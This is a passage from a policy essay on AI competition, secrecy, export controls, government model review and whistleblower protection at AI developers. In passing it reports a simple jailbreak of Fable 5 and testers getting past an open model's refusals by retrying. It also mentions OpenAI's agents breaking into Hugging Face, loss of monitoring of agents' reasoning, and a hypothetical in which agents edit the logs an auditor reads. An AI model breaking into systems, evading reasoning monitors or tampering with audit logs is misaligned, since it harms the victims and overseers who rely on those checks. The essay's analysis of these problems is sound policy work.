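Bostrom is less certain about openness on capabilities. Such openness gives society more time to prepare and lets a government see when it may need to intervene, but could also make rivals race harder. He suggests that a developer might share such information only with selected audiences, such as in a confidential report to a regulator.

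### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

When developers argued in 2026 for and against slowing down, they focused more on what their rivals would do next than on how far those rivals had got. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but he thought it "very hard" to make such an agreement enforceable. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from these remarks.

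By September, Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the usual objection, which is that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. The models above can't test this objection because each competitor chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the other's choice.

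In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, both may instead race forever, and disaster is then certain.

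Faster news doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it can wait for confirmation before stopping itself. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can therefore prevent an agreement that worse monitoring would have allowed. Very fast monitoring makes the agreement possible again, because a firm that stops first doesn't have to wait long for the other to follow.

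*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a race in which firms can pause and restart development. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Two firms can both keep to the speed of safety research if each expects that exceeding it would make the other race as soon as it found out. Hidden internal models weaken this threat. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and firms see each other's models only after six months. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

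Whether this lead is tempting enough to break the agreement depends on the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk is low, the firms won't keep to a safe pace however quickly they see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, they can do so even when they see that progress after a long delay. Transparency matters when the risk is between these levels, because the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short. Developers who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore need to settle that before better information about each other can help.

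This gives embedded evaluators a purpose beyond checking a company's safety claims. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an organisation such as METR could follow a company's internal progress and report it before release, which would reduce the advantage of racing in secret. The evaluator would need to reveal only the pace of development, which is much less useful to a competitor than the methods. METR's published estimate of Anthropic's speedup is close to such a report. But Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so rivals would learn little from its work about whether OpenAI had slowed down.

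The case for early disclosure is probably stronger than the model suggests, because the model assumes that a hidden AI system brings neither profit nor danger until its release. A real system can be dangerous before release, and its developer can use it to speed up research, which would increase the developer's secret lead. But early disclosure of progress helps in the model because it lets a company respond to a rival's breach by racing, so a company that misread an evaluator's report as evidence of a breach could end the agreement by mistake.

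## What do limits on publication and release achieve?

A developer that hides its progress from rivals also hides it from criminals, hostile states, researchers and the public. Developers and governments sometimes withhold AI models or research to keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. This usually only delays the ability's spread, because other people are working on the same problems. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time.

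### How a secret ends

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders who want to run the model without the developer's controls have to steal the weights or train something as good. That delays them, but a leak ends the delay for everyone at once. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

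Keeping methods secret slows their spread, because rivals who don't know how a developer trained its model have to repeat many of its experiments. But methods still get out as staff change jobs and researchers gossip, and rivals have a better idea of where to look once they hear that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other developers built their own within months.

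A developer can also withhold a dangerous finding, such as an unpatched software flaw, which then stays secret until somebody else discovers it. It can withhold a dangerous ability by limiting who may use the model. Abilities can also spread through distillation, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using on Claude. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil a strong reasoning model. Selling a model to everyone leaves it exposed to distillation, which limiting access to a few trusted partners would largely prevent.

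### The physicists' silence

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that February to suggest keeping such results secret. Szilard and his colleagues in New York held back their own papers. Joliot-Curie replied that it was too late because some results were already public, and his team published in March and April. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany had alerted their government to the possibility of a uranium explosive.

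A second attempt to withhold results, in 1940, went better. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite in New York and found that it absorbed few enough, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the figure. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured it himself in early 1941. His sample was probably impure, and his result suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. The first working reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, used graphite.

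Bothe might have noticed his mistake if he had seen Fermi's figure, so this is one of the best candidates for a secret that changed history. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reportedly recognised that impurities were to blame, and the German army may have rejected graphite because purifying it would have cost too much. Germany also spent far less on its bomb project than the United States did. Secrecy may have contributed to the German failure, but it was probably not the main cause.

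In 1940, the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a voluntary system in which journals sent sensitive papers to a committee and delayed publishing them. The journals recorded the date of submission so that authors still got credit for being first. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that Western governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later obtained much of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

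The graphite figure was unusually easy to protect because Bothe could get it wrong without realizing it. AI developers, however, sell products that let rivals see what is possible, so a competitor whose method has failed soon learns that a better one exists.

### Codes that other people found

Two discoveries in cryptography, the study of secret codes, show how much the length of a delay can vary. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept this classified until 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method at MIT in 1977. By 1974, IBM researchers had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers. IBM kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and academics did not publish it until around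 1990.

The NSA had less success in restraining researchers outside its control. In 1977, one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting papers on cryptography at international meetings could violate arms-export rules. Researchers presented their work anyway. In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on a device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, then withdrew it after protests. Justice Department lawyers also advised that year that requiring government approval for such research would violate the First Amendment. The NSA then settled for voluntary review of papers, and the field continued to grow.

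Restrictions on products lasted longer. Until the late 1990s, American companies generally could not export software with strong encryption, and many sold foreigners versions with keys of only 40 bits. In 1995, a French student broke one of these keys in eight days. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but software that accepted weak keys remained in use. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using such keys, so the policy was still making ordinary people less secure 15 years after it ended.

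### From GPT-2 to Astra

The release of GPT-2 was an early experiment with delay. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and it released larger ones in stages until the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. It gave research teams at four universities early access to study misuse, bias and ways of detecting the model's output. The final release came about three months after two students had rebuilt the model. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay helped or that the danger was small from the start.

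OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access to it. Most leading American developers now do the same with their best models, and in 2026 some began to limit that access too. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a programme for partners working on cyber defence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and that Anthropic later expanded the programme. By June, Anthropic had put a newer model, Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards. The partners therefore had a head start of about two months over ordinary customers, who still couldn't use the model's full cyber abilities.

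OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions in September. Outsiders know little about how organisations qualify for restricted access. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access to frontier models in August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

Developers have also delayed publishing what their models discover. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. It had shared the results with outside cryptographers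 and the US government.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, who thought Anthropic had little reason to keep the result secret for so long. People had speculated for weeks that the result could break the encryption protecting the internet, which it can't. Anthropic did need time to test whether the attack could be extended to a practical threat, but the rumours were a drawback of waiting.

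Confidential disclosure can still give defenders time to act. On 2 December, US security agencies said that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

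### Export controls on models

The United States first tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned chips, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allies. The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less capable than the best open ones, since anyone could already download equally capable weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries.

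The department went much further with Anthropic in 2026. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June it received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 19 days.

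Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation that lets the department tell a company directly that it needs a licence.

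Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that the technique exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities.

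If Anthropic is right, the order can only have delayed attackers slightly, while defenders lost a useful tool for almost three weeks. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the outcome, and the government may have known something it didn't share. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Companies could at least tell in advance which models the January 2025 rule covered.

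### A review with secret rules

Ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. The NSA and other agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and can help choose the trusted partners that get access next. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

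The administration had finished the detailed framework by early August, when CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would discuss it with companies. It had not published the framework by 10 September. By then OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part.

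De Mooy accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the process.

| De Mooy's question | What she wants | What was public by early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Published categories of dangerous ability and standards of evidence | A classified benchmark decides |
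| How long does review last? | A fixed maximum, then release unless the government invokes a legal power | Up to 30 days; no public rules on when the period starts or what happens when it ends |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Agencies can help choose partners; no published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No published procedure |
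| What will the public be told? | Annual statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction | No duty to report anything |

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyberattacks and cyber defence, and that a government would want to keep such plans private. It also acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence in the government's checks.

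The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models on them. But De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A similar threshold would let AI developers know in advance whether a model needed review. It would reveal little to an attacker, though a developer might design a model to stay just below it.

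The review also appears to have a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The government can't recall these models if it later changes its mind.

### What a four-month lag measures

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models gives a rough estimate of what withholding weights achieves. Epoch AI compared the two on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. If catching up required an open model to score higher than the closed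 one, the gap would be six months.

Epoch AI warns that the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models without enough public test results, and companies don't always release their best models.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity are similar or somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

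If the leading companies published their weights, the lag would be zero, so in that sense withholding weights accounts for all of it. Keeping methods secret may account for much less. If a company published its complete training method on the day it released a model, a rival might still need three months to train its own version. Keeping the method secret would then account for only one month of a four-month lag.

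Computing power also explains part of the lag. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A wider gap in spending would probably increase the lag even if no company became more secretive. If the companies behind the best open models kept their next ones closed for commercial reasons, the measured lag would also increase, even though no secrets would be better protected.

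Training on a rival's outputs also shortens the lag. Epoch AI thinks it may reduce the computing a developer needs several times over. The lag therefore reflects what companies achieve by withholding their weights while selling access to almost anyone. A model restricted to a few partners might stay ahead for longer, but a state that stole the weights would have no lag.

Defenders may not be able to use all of this time. If hospitals updated their equipment once a year, at times spread evenly over the year, two thirds of it would still lack a fix four months after the fix was released. Published fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

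### Who bears the cost of waiting

Withholding a model's weights has a large advantage when the danger is uncertain, because the developer can still release them later but can't take them back once released. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

But limits on release also deny outside researchers access to the systems they most need to study. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires model weights. Researchers who can examine only open models are studying systems several months behind the ones that worry them. Defenders also lose models they could use. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack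 can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than hospitals can.

Public accountability has also suffered. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June order, the administration told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. People outside the government then had less evidence to judge whether a restriction was justified or a release was safe.

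Restricting access also concentrates power among those who have access and those who grant it. An approved company can find its own security flaws, and perhaps a competitor's, months before the competitor can. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the federal rules are large, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from both left and right wants the rules published.

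Another risk is that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, as Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and the company had sued to overturn the label. This dispute doesn't show that the June shutdown was retaliation, but without published reasons or criteria, neither Anthropic's customers nor its critics can rule that out.

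## How does hidden wrongdoing come to light?

The more a company, an evaluator or a government keeps confidential, the fewer people can notice when something goes wrong. Outside auditors only partly solve this, because they mostly see the records they ask for. An employee may know which records the auditors should have asked for, or that a manager ignored a warning nobody wrote down.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats raised these warnings with OpenAI, citing the New York Times. OpenAI hadn't mentioned them when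 it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group.

Other warnings stayed inside the company for years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, staff began warning OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Employees whose managers don't act on a warning need someone else to tell and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for it.

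### What California protects

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting these things. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so the law still protects her if she makes a reasonable mistake.

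A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Their officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except for anyone accused in a report.

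SB 53 protects safety disclosures on two grounds. The first covers risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The second, which may be more useful, covers violations of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise the high threshold of the first ground but leave out the second. If a large developer's published framework promises to monitor every test of its agents, an employee can report an unmonitored test as a violation without showing that it could cause harm on that scale.

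If a developer dismisses an employee who made a report, SB 53 requires her to show first that the report probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that the developer would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. The developer would win on this point under the usual civil standard, which requires only more than 50%, but would probably lose under SB 53.

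Moving the burden of proof to the company helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

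Under SB 53, a court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins her case, but the law doesn't set an amount of compensation. While the case continues, she can ask for a temporary order, for example to keep her job. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should give the first sign of whether anyone uses the law.

### Did late amendments weaken it?

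Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text supports the claim about eligibility. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Under SB 53, an engineer who maintains servers and notices that a monitor is off may not qualify for protection, and a contractor hired to attack a model's safeguards would not. Because the company assigns responsibilities, it also has some influence over who is covered.

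"Illusion" is too strong, though. Safety staff get a favourable burden of proof, and other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute, such as SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. The server engineer could therefore still report that her company had broken its own framework, although this law lets employers enforce rules that protect trade secrets. The narrow definition matters most when she sees a danger but no violation of the law.

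### Protection elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's labour law. Employees in Illinois can use the state's general Whistleblower Act. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The table compares these laws with SB 53 and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress.

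| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | If the employer retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Employer must justify its action by clear and convincing evidence; attorney's fees; temporary court orders |
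| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay and further damages |
| New York Labor Law | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement and back pay; punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
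| EU directive and AI Act | Current, former and prospective workers; contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channels, authorities; the public in limited cases | Employer must justify its action; national law sets remedies |
| Federal bill (pending) | Current and former employees; contractors | Security vulnerabilities; violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The company or the federal government | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

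According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and New York is the exception because it also protects reports of danger. Illinois has had a similar standard since January 2025. Both states' general laws protect employees who report dangers well short of 50 deaths, which makes them broader than California's special law.

The EU directive covers only breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a dangerous practice is more likely to be a breach in the EU than in California. The directive also protects someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It works through member states' national laws, however, and would probably do little to protect a researcher in San Francisco.

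Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November 2026. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has support in both parties, so the change of control needn't end its chances.

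According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the federal programme for securities fraud.

### The exit agreements of 2024

A non-disparagement agreement stops an employee from criticising the company even when everything she says is already public, whereas a confidentiality agreement only stops her from revealing secrets. In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI backed down and told former employees it would not cancel their equity.

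That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

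Two years later, OpenAI's staff could criticise it quite openly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post from 11 September 2026 in which the safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. They can do so mostly because company policy allows it. SB 53 overrides contracts that block a protected report, but doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements in general.

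### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after that post, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a 1 September report in The Information that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking anything to reporters.

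Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. He says the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had first removed company secrets.

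Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately, by her account. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to the company, each researcher broke its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's research leaders said they generally keep employment matters private, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety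 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also said that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of a man who allegedly hid a recording device in an executive conference room while working as an OpenAI engineer. But OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information the three researchers mishandled. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the researchers had shared and with whom. No reply appears to be public, and no court or agency appears to have ruled on the dispute.

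The dismissed researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Those agreements don't settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Such fear is likely even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will avoid anything similar.

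SB 53 would probably not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, since neither is on its list of recipients. Warnings to managers might be protected if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific catastrophic danger. If a researcher sued and showed that such a warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, which would probably require producing the evidence it has so far kept private.

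### Protecting reports without licensing leaks

In their open letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A law could set these rules for every developer.

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's agents can edit the logs an auditor will read. The law would name the people she can tell, such as the attorney general, the regulator, the board's safety committee and any auditor the company has already let in. Including the auditor would go beyond SB 53, but the risk would be modest because the auditor has already promised to keep the company's secrets.

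An employee reporting wrongdoing would use a secure channel run by the recipient, which would keep an encrypted record of what she sent and when. If she used disappearing messages instead, she and her employer might both be unable to prove whether she had leaked anything. She would send a description of the wrongdoing and a few log entries, but not the model's weights or design. An investigator who needed more could demand it from the company.

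The engineer would need to believe in good faith, and on reasonable grounds, that the problem was real. She would keep her protection even if the company turned out to have a second log that the agents couldn't edit. She would lose it if she gave the same files to a rival or sold them. Federal trade secret law already makes a similar distinction. Since 2016, it has protected people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

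Companies could object that an employee who expects to be dismissed might file a report just to gain protection. Performance records from before the report would help a company respond in such a case. Keeping the employee anonymous is a harder problem. If only four people knew about the logs, her managers could probably guess who had reported them.

A rule limited to violations of law would also miss conduct that is dangerous but legal. If a company planned to train a model whose reasoning nobody could read, an employee might have no violation to report, because no American frontier law requires that reasoning to be readable. A "substantial and specific danger" standard would cover more cases, but Wang's main concern, that AI development is moving too fast, probably wouldn't be specific enough to qualify.

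Even a protected report may achieve little if the recipient can't act on it. California's attorney general can't use SB 53 to stop a reckless training run that breaks neither the law nor the company's framework. The employee can still argue inside the company, or resign and criticise it publicly without revealing secrets. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that such pressure works partly because companies fear losing talented staff who decide they are working for the "bad guys". Lawmakers noticed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the industry.
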